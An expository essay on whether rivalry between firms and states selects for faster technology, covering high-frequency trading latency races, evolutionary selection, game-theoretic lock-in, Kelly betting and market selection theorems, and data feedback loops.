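# Competition, prediction and speed: whether rivalry between firms and states selects for faster technology, and whether it can be slowed

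## The argument and the terms it needs

Firms and states that compete often end up trading faster, building weapons faster, or training more capable artificial intelligence (AI) sooner. A common explanation is that whoever forecasts better and computes faster wins, then spends the winnings on better forecasts and faster computers, so everyone has to speed up, including those who would prefer a slower pace.

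Share trading offers a small, well-measured example. In 2010 the company Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between the financial markets of Chicago and New York, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) quotes an industry observer as saying that "anybody pinging both markets has to be on this line, or they're dead". Trading firms reportedly paid up to $300,000 a month for access (Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). Microwave links then cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds, and firms that had paid for the cable to keep up with rivals had to pay again for the same reason. Using the exchanges' time-stamped price records, Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2012) found that the one-way delay fell by 3 milliseconds between April 2010 and August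 2012.

### Five claims

The argument combines five claims.

1. Competition rewards better forecasts. A competitor has a *prediction advantage* when its forecasts are more accurate or earlier than a rival's, on matters that affect the payoff of both.
2. Competition rewards faster computation.
3. These advantages compound, so that a lead today makes a larger lead tomorrow more likely.
4. Rivals therefore accelerate. Their contest is a *race*: the reward depends on being ahead, and each gains by moving faster than the others.
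5. No competitor can stop alone, though all might stop together.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A grain merchant who foresees a poor harvest three months ahead makes money from the forecast, but would make no more by finishing the calculation a second sooner. Speed can also be profitable without producing a lead that compounds. On the Chicago route, rivals could rent the same cable, and a different technology wiped out the cable's lead within three years. Where a lead does compound, a competitor far behind may sensibly give up, and the leader can then slow down. And rivals may all be accelerating even though any one of them could move at little cost to a business where speed matters less.

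The claim that nobody can stop alone, but that all might stop together, has two parts that need separate support. The first is about incentives. The second also requires some way to make an agreement and to notice when someone breaks it.

Two conversations reported by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie show how people inside a firm experience speeding up and being unable to stop. In *Be grateful for drizzle* (MacKenzie 2014), a former trader describes a firm that was losing the speed race and set out to remove every detectable source of delay from its systems, including an automatic risk check. Later, a colleague's program went live with a plus sign where a minus belonged, and began doubling and redoubling its positions. The colleague took 52 seconds to notice, by which time the firm had lost $3 million. A manager calculated that another 20 seconds would have bankrupted it. In the other conversation,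 a Chicago programmer called the competition "a fun ride but bloody let us off!" The programmer wanted the regulator to allow trades only once every hundred milliseconds, for everybody, but did not expect this to happen because too many people benefit from the present arrangement. These are single recollections from one industry, but they show that a participant can dislike a race, understand it and still keep competing.

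### Selection and incentive response

Two processes can make an industry faster, often at the same time. *Selection* is a change in who holds resources that happens because some competitors grow and others shrink or disappear, whether or not anyone intends it. *Incentive response* happens when a competitor deliberately changes its behaviour because it foresees a gain or a loss.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) gives an example of selection in which no firm adjusts. Suppose wages rise and no business owner changes their workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm in the industry ends up using less labour. Alchian described this as the environment "adopting" firms, as opposed to firms "adapting" to the environment. Imitation, in which a firm copies whatever seems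 to have worked for others, is a form of adapting and therefore an incentive response.

Both processes appear in the later history of the Chicago route. *Just how fast?* (MacKenzie 2019) recounts that, from 2010 on, companies built 17 competing microwave links between the Chicago exchange's computers and those in New Jersey, and that only three firms remained in the race by 2019. Selection would have raised the average speed even if these three had never upgraded their equipment, because the slower links failed. The incentive response came in 2017, when it emerged that a company affiliated to the trading firm Jump had paid $14 million for a field across the road from the exchange's computers and had put up antennae there that saved about a microsecond (a millionth of a second). The other two competitors, which in MacKenzie's words "had no alternative", then built their own antennae close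 by.

Anyone who wants to slow a race needs to know whether incentives or selection is driving it. A competitor's response to incentives depends on what it expects its rivals to do, so a believable promise from them can change it. Selection does not depend on expectations. If one manager is persuaded to be careful, a less careful firm may take over the customers. But selection needs time for the losers to fail, and Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that it can operate only on kinds of behaviour that some competitor already shows. That condition is easy to meet among thousands of small traders. Among a handful of large companies, or two governments, few competitors ever disappear, so foresight must explain most of their behaviour.

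### Relative advantage and the Red Queen

Alchian argues that a firm survives by making a profit, and that it makes a profit by being better than its actual competitors, however poor they are: "The award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." Survival therefore depends on a firm's *relative* advantage, which is how far it is ahead of or behind its rivals, rather than its *absolute* advantage, which is its improvement over its own past performance.

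Competition by itself therefore sets no particular pace, a point the accelerating story tends to leave out. If all the runners loaf, one of them still wins. The pace rises only if a competitor expects to gain by running faster, or a newcomer happens to be quicker. Everyone can then improve a great deal without anyone being better placed. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen 1993) gives the example of trees in a forest, each growing taller to escape the shade of its neighbours. On average they gather as much sunlight as before, but they spend far more resources on trunks.

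The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the *Red Queen hypothesis* in 1973 to explain a pattern in fossils. He took the name from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". As *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) explains, old lineages within a given group of organisms seemed as likely to die out as young ones. In other words, the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet, stayed constant. If that rate is δ, then N₀ species dwindle to N₀e^(−δt) after time t, and half of them are gone after (ln 2)/δ. Van Valen argued that species keep improving, but their enemies and competitors improve too, so improvement doesn't make them lastingly safer.

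Biologists dispute how well the fossils support this. The rival "Court Jester" model attributes more of the change over long periods to climate and geology. A more important problem for firms is that Van Valen treated competition between species and conflict between enemies alike, while later theory separates them. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues conclude in *Running with the Red Queen* (2014) that competition is generally unlikely to drive endless change, because competitors evolve apart and so compete less. Conflict between parasites and their hosts sustains such change far better.

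Dawkins and Krebs had drawn a similar distinction in *Arms races between and within species*. In an asymmetrical arms race, the two sides have opposite goals, as when cuckoo eggs come to resemble their hosts' eggs and the hosts get better at spotting them. In a symmetrical race, both sides have the same goal. Dawkins and Krebs thought symmetrical races between species were unlikely to matter much, because competing species tend to diverge. They expected more escalation within a species, for instance among competing males.

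Whether the rivals can diverge determines which of these a commercial rivalry resembles. Two firms with the same customers may be able to specialise, but two traders reacting to the same price change cannot, because the exchange handles messages one at a time and only the earliest gets the trade.

Biological races also end, so the Red Queen is poor evidence that the running never stops, though it is a useful name for running without gaining ground. One side may die out, both may settle where neither gains by further change, or rising costs may stop the escalation. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which bacteria at first became more resistant to a virus that infects them, while the virus became more infectious. As the costs of resistance mounted, this escalation gave way to a turnover of different types, with no further rise in resistance or infectivity.

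### The prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium and lock-in

Alchian's paper and the best-known model of a harmful race are both connected to the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *One analogy can hide another (2009)* traces Alchian's thinking about uncertainty to work on military systems at RAND. The model is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised there in early 1950. It was later named after a story about two arrested robbers who must each decide whether to confess.

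The same game fits two firms that must each choose between holding their pace and speeding up. In each cell of the table, the first number is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's. The numbers only rank the results, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Firm B holds its pace | Firm B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds its pace** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A speeds up** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds its pace, A gets 3 by holding and 4 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets 1 by holding and 2 by speeding up. So A does better by speeding up whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both speed up and get 2 each, though they would each have got 3 if both had held their pace. Budish and colleagues interpret the traders' spending on speed as a game of this kind.

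The outcome in which both speed up is an *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. This is a combination of choices from which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. Calling an outcome an equilibrium does not mean that it is good or that people will choose it. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, the pair did not settle into constant defection, the move that corresponds to speeding up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Nash replied that a hundred rounds make a different game from one. When players expect to meet again, with no fixed last round, each can punish the other later for defecting now, and steady cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

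*Lock-in* is a situation in which no competitor gains by slowing down alone, although all would gain if all slowed. The lower right cell of the table fits that description, but so do cells in other games. Suppose a firm that speeds up alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because its hurried product fails. A's best reply is then to match B, holding pace if B holds and speeding up if B speeds up. The game now has two equilibria, and firms in the fast one are still locked in. Reassurance might be enough to get them out, because each firm would keep an agreement to slow down as long as it trusted the other to keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each firm would break such an agreement if it could do so unpunished.

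The option to exit can remove the lock. If either firm can withdraw from the contest and thereby give both a payoff between 2 and 3, a firm whose rival speeds up does better by withdrawing, so mutual acceleration is no longer an equilibrium.

Economists mostly know the term lock-in from Brian Arthur, who applied it to which technology people use, whereas lock-in to a race concerns how fast competitors move. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A few chance early adoptions can tip the whole economy towards one technology, which need not be the best one and which ordinary taxes or subsidies may fail to dislodge. The research institute IIASA, where Arthur wrote up the idea, gives the QWERTY keyboard as an illustration. Lock-in to a race doesn't depend on such accidents of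 history, because if the same firms started again from level positions with the same payoffs, they would immediately face the same pressure. Increasing returns are still relevant to the claim that advantages compound, and a race can contain both kinds of lock-in.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal theory can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that competition *always* has a particular effect. Blume and Easley's survey, for example, describes some model economies in which markets select for accurate beliefs and others in which they do not. A theorem cannot establish which of these models matches the real economy.

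A laboratory experiment comes closer to real behavior. The experimenter sets the payoffs, changes one of them, and sees whether people speed up, which makes it the best available test of how incentives affect behavior. But the stakes are usually small, and the contest may last only an hour. An experiment also provides little evidence about selection unless its design lets some players grow and others fail.

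Exchange records have neither weakness. They cover millions of trades made with real money, and their timestamps are precise enough that Laughlin and colleagues could detect a new cable from the data alone. But they don't show why traders acted as they did, and trading is an unusual contest, with many tiny prizes that go to whoever is first. Results from trading may not apply to a business in which a product takes years to build and a careful firm can still sell to customers whom a hasty one has let down.

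In field studies of ordinary industries, luck can look like skill. Alchian illustrated this with a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair played until the winner of the first toss had been brought back level, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Likewise, a firm that has led its market for decades may owe its position to better forecasts or to luck, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many firms started. Asking the managers does not settle the matter. Interviews and company documents are good evidence of incentive response, which concerns people's reasons for acting, but they do not reveal selection, as the wage example shows. A company explaining why it cannot slow down also has an interest in pointing to its rivals.

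Most of the evidence on whether competitors can stop together comes from arms races between states, because some of them ended in treaties whose results historians can follow for decades. These cases are few and differ in almost every respect, so they are better evidence that an outcome is possible than of how likely it is. The conduct of AI developers and governments is the most direct evidence about AI, but it covers the shortest period, and much of the record comes from the competitors' own announcements.

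## Theory: when competition rewards accurate forecasts

The idea that markets eliminate bad decision-makers began as a reply to critics who doubted that managers could do the calculations needed to maximise profits. Alchian contributed the point that a firm's survival depends on profit, however the firm comes by it. In 1953 Milton Friedman went further. He argued that firms that happen to behave as profit maximisers will prosper and expand while the rest lose resources, so economists may as well assume that firms maximise profits. In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied the argument to share prices. They argued that traders who forecast better than average grow richer, so their trades carry more weight and prices move closer to true values.

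Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace this history and call the idea the *market selection hypothesis*. They note that nobody had investigated it formally until recently. Economists have since found that it holds under conditions that can be stated exactly, and that it fails in several ways outside them.

### Betting on a biased coin

The mathematics comes from gambling. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can still bet at even odds. Each tip is right with probability q, say 0.6, and wrong with probability p = 1 − q.

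Staking everything on every tip gives the highest average winnings. It multiplies the expected capital by 1.2 per bet, or by about 80 million over 100 bets. But this average comes entirely from the one case in which all 100 tips are right, because a single wrong tip leaves the gambler with nothing.

Suppose instead that the gambler always stakes the same fraction f of the capital. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses in N bets, a starting capital V₀ has become

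V = V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over many bets the share of wins approaches q, so the logarithm of capital grows per bet by

G = q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f).

G is largest where q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), which gives f = q − p. If q is 0.6, the gambler should stake 20% of their capital on each bet. G is then 0.0201 (this and all the figures below use natural logarithms), so capital typically grows about 7.5-fold in 100 bets. If the gambler stakes 40%, G is slightly negative, and they slowly lose money even though the bets are in their favour.

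Kelly stressed that the logarithm appears because winnings multiply when the gambler reinvests them, not because of how much the gambler enjoys money. In his counterexample, a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and no reinvestment should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return every time.

Staking 20% of the capital on heads and holding back 80% has the same effect as betting 60% on heads and 40% on tails. In general, if the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should divide the capital among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities and ignore the posted odds. Economists call this betting one's beliefs.

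### Two bettors and a price

Suppose two people bet against each other on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Anna believes the chance of heads is 60%, and Ben believes it is 50%. One kind of ticket pays 1 if the coin lands heads, the other pays 1 if it lands tails, and each person splits their wealth between the two in proportion to their beliefs. The price of a heads ticket is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so if they start equally rich it is 0.55.

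Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, derive what happens next. After heads, Anna's wealth changes by a factor of 0.60/0.55 and Ben's by 0.50/0.55. The price drops out when one divides the two, so the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's rises by a factor of 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. After tails it falls by a factor of 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

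0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.1094 − 0.0893 = 0.0201 per round.

This number is the *relative entropy* of Ben's beliefs, a measure of how far a forecaster's probabilities lie from the true ones. If the true probability of outcome s is q_s and the forecaster's is b_s, it is

I(b) = Σ q_s ln(q_s / b_s).

The relative entropy is zero for Anna, who is right, and 0.0201 for Ben. For any two bettors with fixed beliefs, the logarithm of their wealth ratio grows in the long run at a rate equal to the difference between their relative entropies. After 100 rounds, the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's has typically grown to about 7.5 times its starting value.

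Ben still has about an 18% chance of being ahead by luck after 100 rounds, because he leads whenever the coin lands heads 55 times or fewer. After 1,000 rounds, his chance is below one in a thousand.

Anna wins as long as her belief is closer to the truth than Ben's. If her belief were 55%, she would still end up with nearly all the money, but the price would settle at 0.55, which is wrong. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, describe such a market as a Bayesian learner. The traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a statistician's confidence in each trader's theory would under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities from evidence. Blume and Easley conclude that selection cannot make this market better informed than its best trader.

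Selection among traders can even make a market's price less accurate. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014) simulated an event with a true probability of 0.6 and two traders who put it at 0.3 and 0.8. When both staked the full amount prescribed by Kelly's rule, the second trader ended up with all the money and the price went to 0.8. When both staked only a hundredth of that amount, both survived and the average price was close to 0.6, because their errors offset each other.

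### The theorems and the survival index

Real traders also choose how much of their wealth to save, and this changes the result. Blume and Easley (1992) took saving rates as given. They showed that if everyone saves at the same rate, a trader who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kelly's gambler does, eventually owns everything. If no trader does this, the richest need not be the most accurate. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and proved that, among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately drive out those who do not. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every economy that meets three conditions.

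The first condition is *complete markets*, meaning that for every possible event, traders can buy or sell something that pays out if it happens. The second is a bounded endowment, meaning that the total quantity of goods neither grows without limit nor shrinks towards nothing. The third is equal patience. Economists measure patience by a *discount factor*, the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person puts on consumption one period from now compared with consumption today. Without equal patience, the market may select those who save the most, even if others forecast more accurately (Dindo and Massari, 2019, *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*).

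Attitudes to risk are not among the conditions, which is surprising given Kelly's result. Blume and Easley explain the intuition in their survey for the New Palgrave dictionary. Over an infinite future, Ben considers any sequence with 60% heads practically impossible, so he sells what he would own in such sequences to get more in those with 50% heads. Anna makes the opposite trade. The sequence that occurs has 60% heads, and Ben has sold his claim to it. If Ben were cautious, he would sell more slowly, but complete markets would still let him sell the whole claim eventually.

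When patience differs, a trader's fate depends on a *survival index*:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy.

If one trader has a lower index than another, that trader's share of consumption goes to zero. Suppose Anna, who is right about the coin, has a discount factor of 0.96, and Ben has one of 0.99.

| | Belief in heads | Discount factor | ln(discount factor) | Relative entropy | Survival index |
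|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 60% | 0.96 | −0.0408 | 0 | −0.0408 |
| **Ben** | 50% | 0.99 | −0.0101 | 0.0201 | −0.0302 |

Ben outlasts Anna. With logarithmic utility, the case that Blume and Easley work through, each trader saves a fraction of wealth equal to their discount factor, so Anna consumes 4% of her wealth each round and Ben 1%. Over 100 rounds, Anna's accuracy multiplies her wealth relative to Ben's by 7.5, but Ben's saving multiplies his wealth relative to hers by nearly 22. The price eventually settles at Ben's mistaken forecast of 50%. Anna would need a discount factor above roughly 0.970 to outlast Ben.

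The index treats beliefs as fixed. When traders learn from experience, their survival also depends on how fast they learn. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey compares Bayesian traders who all eventually find the truth but start with different numbers of unknown quantities to estimate. Those with more to estimate learn more slowly, and this alone is enough to drive them out of the market.

Easley and colleagues show that starting with few possibilities is also risky. A Bayesian whose short list of theories includes the true one drives out any cautious learning algorithm that starts without a list. If every theory on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian is driven out and the cautious learner survives. The same happens if the Bayesian makes tiny random errors in updating. Faster learning therefore wins only if the learner starts with roughly the right theory.

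### Where accuracy loses

Traders cannot bet on everything they disagree about, and this can allow a worse forecaster to end up with nearly all the wealth. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey gives an example in which two traders save by buying the only available asset. One knows that it will double their money, while the other wrongly expects it to triple and therefore saves more in every period. Both earn the same actual return, so the correct trader's share of their combined wealth falls from one half to under 2% in ten periods. If the two could bet directly on the asset's return, the optimist would lose those bets. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it requires only that optimists save more and that nobody can bet against them. Both conditions are plausible for a firm that invests heavily in a new technology because it overestimates the returns.

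A growing economy can also break the link between accuracy and survival. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that the link holds if either endowments or traders' relative risk aversion (how strongly they dislike gambling with a given share of their wealth) is bounded. If neither is bounded, survival depends on how traders' forecast errors compare with their attitudes to risk. They also find that a trader's influence on prices is distinct from survival, because it depends on how much the trader's share of consumption fluctuates rather than on how large that share is.

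Blume and Easley also consider traders whose preferences differ. When the economy grows steadily, people who strongly prefer smooth consumption spend more today because they expect to be richer later. In the coin example, suppose the economy grows by 3% per round, both traders are equally patient, and Anna's relative risk aversion is 1.5 while Ben's is 0.5. Under Blume and Easley's formula, Ben then has an advantage of 0.03 per round, which is more than the 0.0201 he loses through his mistake.

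Whether luck can keep overconfident traders in the market has been harder to settle. In 1991 De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that such traders could survive as a group. Most would fail, but a few would be lucky with risky bets and grow fast enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reply that this argument takes two limits in the wrong order, letting the number of traders go to infinity before time does. With any finite number of traders, each overconfident trader's share eventually goes to zero, so the group's does too.

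*Market selection in large economies* (Massari 2019) describes a setting in which lucky traders do beat skilled ones. An urn starts with one red and one white ball. In each round someone draws a ball, whose colour decides the state of the economy, and puts it back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders can see into the urn. Each unskilled trader has a fixed belief about the chance of red, and between them their beliefs cover every value from 0 to 1. The proportion of red balls drifts towards a level that nobody could have predicted, and the unskilled traders whose belief happens to match it do extremely well. If relative risk aversion is below 1, the unskilled also save more as a group, because each expects high returns in the futures they consider likely, and the skilled traders lose everything.

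Prices in Massari's economy still become accurate, so accurate prices don't prove that the traders who grew rich are good forecasters. No real market has infinitely many kinds of trader, but the example is a reason for caution about crowded markets, where someone will always have held the belief that turned out to be right.

Rare disasters are another problem, because the theorems concern only the very long run. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. A careful trader believes the chance is 1%, and a careless one believes it is 0.1%. In every quiet year the careless trader gains about 0.9% on the careful one. The chance of 50 quiet years in a row is about 60%, and after them the careless trader's wealth has grown 57% relative to the careful trader's. When the disaster comes, that relative wealth falls by a factor of ten. The careful trader is then ahead, as the theorems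 imply, but selection may have favoured the careless one for most of a working lifetime. *Does the Market Anticipate?* (2026) models a related case. While little information about a possible change is arriving, traders who ignore the risk beat those who try to infer it, and a risk that some traders know about can stay out of prices indefinitely.

Forecasts also cost money. In the coin example, Anna's better forecast is worth about 2% of her wealth per round, so she falls behind Ben if she pays more than that for it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices reveal everything informed traders know, uninformed traders can learn it from prices for free, and nobody has a reason to pay for information. Research can therefore be profitable only if prices don't reveal everything it finds. The New Palgrave survey cites a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders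 pay for their information and uninformed traders still survive. The advantage from buying better forecasts depends partly on how much of them rivals can infer from the buyer's visible actions.

### Firms that maximise profit and fail

Friedman's original claim was about firms. Sidney Winter, and later Richard Nelson and Winter in a 1982 book, tested it with models in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. If prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology, one decision rule is the most profitable whatever else happens, and firms that use it come to dominate.

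In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) allow prices to change as capital flows to one kind of firm. Changes in the prices of what that kind of firm buys and sells may make another kind more profitable. The process may never stabilize, and efficient firms can lose out to inefficient ones.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner raised a more basic objection in 1999. When profits are uncertain, a firm that serves its owners well maximises the expected value of its dividends, with later dividends discounted. Such a firm keeps a limited cash reserve and pays out the rest. A long enough run of losses will exhaust any such reserve, and given enough time, such a run is certain to come.

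Suppose a firm starts with ten units in reserve, and each year gains one unit with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4. If it pays out everything above ten, it is certain to fail eventually. If it never pays out anything, its chance of ever failing is (0.4/0.6)^10, or less than 2%. Dutta and Radner conclude that, if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, almost all the firms that survive for a long time will be ones that did not maximise profits. A study of only the survivors would therefore show much more about how thrift helps firms survive than about what made money for their owners.

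### The fitness value of information

The same mathematics applies to living things, because offspring multiply as reinvested winnings do. A desert plant might grow where wet and dry years are equally likely, and produce some seeds that survive only in wet years and others that survive only in dry ones. If nothing indicates which kind of year is coming, the plant does best in the long run by producing half of each. This strategy follows Kelly's rule, and biologists call it bet-hedging.

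Now suppose that a cue, such as the temperature in autumn, predicts the year's weather correctly 60% of the time. If a lineage follows the cue and makes 60% of its seeds the kind suited to the predicted weather, the natural logarithm of its size rises by 0.0201 more per generation than that of a lineage that ignores the cue, the same figure as in the coin example. After 100 generations it typically outnumbers the other lineage by 7.5 to 1. Biologists call this gain in long-run growth the *fitness value* of the information. Here it equals Kelly's rate of transmission, the amount of information about the weather that the cue carries. The gain is the same even if seeds do up to two-thirds as well in the wrong weather as in the right, provided that the lineage adjusts its mix. If they do better than that in the wrong weather, the gain is smaller.

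This result depends on all the seeds facing the same weather. If each seed landed in a separate patch with its own weather and cue, the lineage would do best by always producing the kind of seed the cue indicated, and would gain ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, per generation. It would not need to hedge, because a mistake would kill only one seed. A company that stakes everything on one forecast is like the plant whose seeds all face the same weather.

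Researchers disagree about how far the parallel extends to markets. Norman proves that with logarithmic utility, and beliefs that depend only on the current state, traders' shares of consumption follow the *replicator dynamics*, the standard equation for how types spread through a population. Blume and Easley are wary of applying the equation where nobody has derived it from how people trade, and they point out that markets have nothing resembling genes. For forecasting, the most important difference is that markets have no counterpart to mutation. Plants keep producing new variants without anyone intending it, whereas a better forecasting method usually exists only because somebody expected to gain from developing it. If no competitor has one, selection can only favor the best of the methods already in use.

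Competition can take a long time to reward the better forecaster. In the coin example, Anna needs nearly 300 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead of Ben. A trading firm may make that many bets in a morning, but a company that releases one major product every two years would need almost six centuries. A larger difference in accuracy shows much sooner. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time and Ben still believed 50%, Anna would typically be ten times richer than Ben after seven rounds.

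Competition is therefore most likely to reward better forecasts when rivals bet often, can bet on what they disagree about, and save at similar rates. Among a few large companies or states, a competitor with mediocre forecasts and patient backers may well outlast a better forecaster who spends more freely.

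## Theory: how a lead in data or computing can grow

Anna grows richer than Ben because she starts with a better forecast, but her winnings do not improve that forecast, even after a thousand rounds. An advantage compounds only if the winner can turn its gains into better forecasts or faster computation, and these bring further gains. How well this works depends on what the winner spends the gains on.

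### A contest of pure computation

In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard describes a game in which only computing power matters. In each round, an *evader* chooses 0 or 1 and a *predictor* guesses the choice. The predictor wins if the guess is right; otherwise the evader wins. Each player sees all of the other's earlier moves. Both are programs with no source of randomness, so anyone who knew a player's program could work out its moves in advance.

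Hibbard proves that for any limit on computing time per move, some predictor eventually beats every evader that stays within the limit. Before each guess, this predictor runs every possible evader program up to a certain length, which grows by one symbol each round. It discards the programs that don't reproduce the evader's moves so far, then guesses whatever the first remaining program on its list would do next. Each wrong program can make it lose only one round, because the mistake rules that program out. Only a finite number of programs come before the evader's own on the list, so after some point the predictor never loses again. An evader can use the same method to work out the predictor's next guess, then choose the opposite.

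The method requires an enormous advantage in computing power. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra symbol, so by the hundredth round the predictor has to simulate about 2.5 × 10³⁰ opponents. By the four-hundredth round, the number of opponents exceeds 10¹²⁰, which is an estimate Hibbard cites for how many operations the universe could have performed in its history. The proof gives no reason to think that a player with twice its rival's computing power would win more than half the rounds.

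To study players with modest resources, Hibbard wrote software in which two players used lookup tables to learn each other's habits, with the size of each table representing the player's computing power. The tables started at the same size, and a player's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually got all the resources and kept them. This is some evidence that a small lead can grow, but part of the result is built into the rules, which give resources to the winner of every round, whereas a company doesn't acquire its rival's computers just by forecasting better.

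The weaker player can also defend itself by tossing a fair coin to choose its moves, which wins it half the rounds on average, however powerful its opponent is. When Hibbard made random moves more frequent, neither player could keep all the resources. The moves must be truly random, since an opponent with enough computing power could learn to predict an ordinary random-number program. A footballer taking a penalty can use this defence by choosing a side at random, but few real contests allow it. A car maker, for example, cannot choose its next model at random.

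Hibbard suggests that financial markets, warfare and politics contain variants of the game, and that the resulting arms race in computing may help explain growing income inequality. He gives no data to support this. The game is also much simpler than these settings, because one player's gain is always the other's loss and knowledge of the outside world doesn't help.

### The data feedback loop

Most of what businesses forecast, such as next month's demand, does not adapt to avoid being predicted. These forecasts require data, which customers supply as they buy. In the *data feedback loop*, better predictions bring more business, which yields more data, which improves predictions.

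*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) describes a feedback loop between data and production. In each period, a firm chooses a production technique without knowing which is best. One part of the best technique drifts over time, and another varies unpredictably from period to period. The further the firm's choice is from the best technique, the worse its goods are. Each unit it produces yields data about the drifting part. With more data, the firm chooses better, earns more on each unit and so produces more, which gives it still more data.

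When data are scarce, collecting them can bring a firm increasing returns, meaning that each addition to its knowledge makes the next one larger. Scarcity can also create a *poverty trap*, in which a firm with little data makes poor goods and earns little on them, so it produces little and stays short of data. Some new firms can become profitable only by first selling at a loss to collect data, and Farboodi and Veldkamp compare them to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it made a profit. A newcomer also has a harder time than the established firms did, because they started when every firm was short of data and good products were scarce enough to fetch high prices. The newcomer has to sell at prices that well-informed rivals have driven down.

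The trap appears only under some assumptions about costs and prices. Diminishing returns always outweigh the loop eventually, and under other assumptions they do so from the start. Suppose that a firm's *error variance*, the average squared error of its forecasts, is 1/(1 + n) + 0.25, where n is the number of data points. More data reduces the first term, but the 0.25 comes from events that nobody can foresee.

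| Data points | Error that more data could remove | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.341 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.298 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.260 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.255 |

Going from 10 to 20 data points cuts the total error by 13%, but going from 100 to 200 cuts it by only 2%. A lead in data also becomes less valuable as both firms collect more. A firm with 200 data points has an error variance 0.043 lower than a rival with 20. If both increase their data tenfold, the leader still has ten times as much as the rival, but the difference in error variance falls to less than 0.005.

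Data also go out of date, and in this model a large stock does so faster than a small one. Let Ω be the firm's stock of knowledge, which is 1 divided by the removable part of its error variance. If the firm collects nothing new, the share of the stock it loses in one period is

1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω),

where σ² measures how much the best technique shifts in each period and ρ how persistent its position is. With ρ = 1 and σ² = 0.01, a firm with a stock of 10 loses 9% of it, while a firm with a stock of 100 loses half. A tenfold lead thus shrinks to 5.5-fold in a single period. The actual speed depends on the subject. In *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), text lost about half its value for predicting the next word in seven to eight years.

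Farboodi and Veldkamp also fitted the model to the American economy. They estimate that unlimited data would have raised output by almost 30% in 2003 but only 12% in 2018, because by then firms had collected much of the most useful data.

Firms may keep collecting data even when it brings no overall benefit. In one version of the model, firms use data to win customers from each other, and each firm's better marketing lowers the value of everyone else's. In the extreme case, the losses cancel all the gains. Firms are still locked into collecting just as much data, as in a prisoner's dilemma, because a single small firm has almost no effect on the total. The model is less useful for understanding how a leader fends off a challenger, because its firms are too small to influence prices and do not react to one another.

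### When customer data protect a leader

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, study two firms that do react to each other. An incumbent and an entrant set prices in every period, and all customers buy from whichever firm makes the better offer. The winner learns from serving them, which makes its product more valuable in later periods. Whichever firm wins the first period therefore wins every later one.

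If two firms' products are otherwise equally good, the firm whose learning is worth more over the whole future wins, and that may not be the firm with more data. This is because both firms know what future learning would be worth to them, and either can sell at a loss today to get it.

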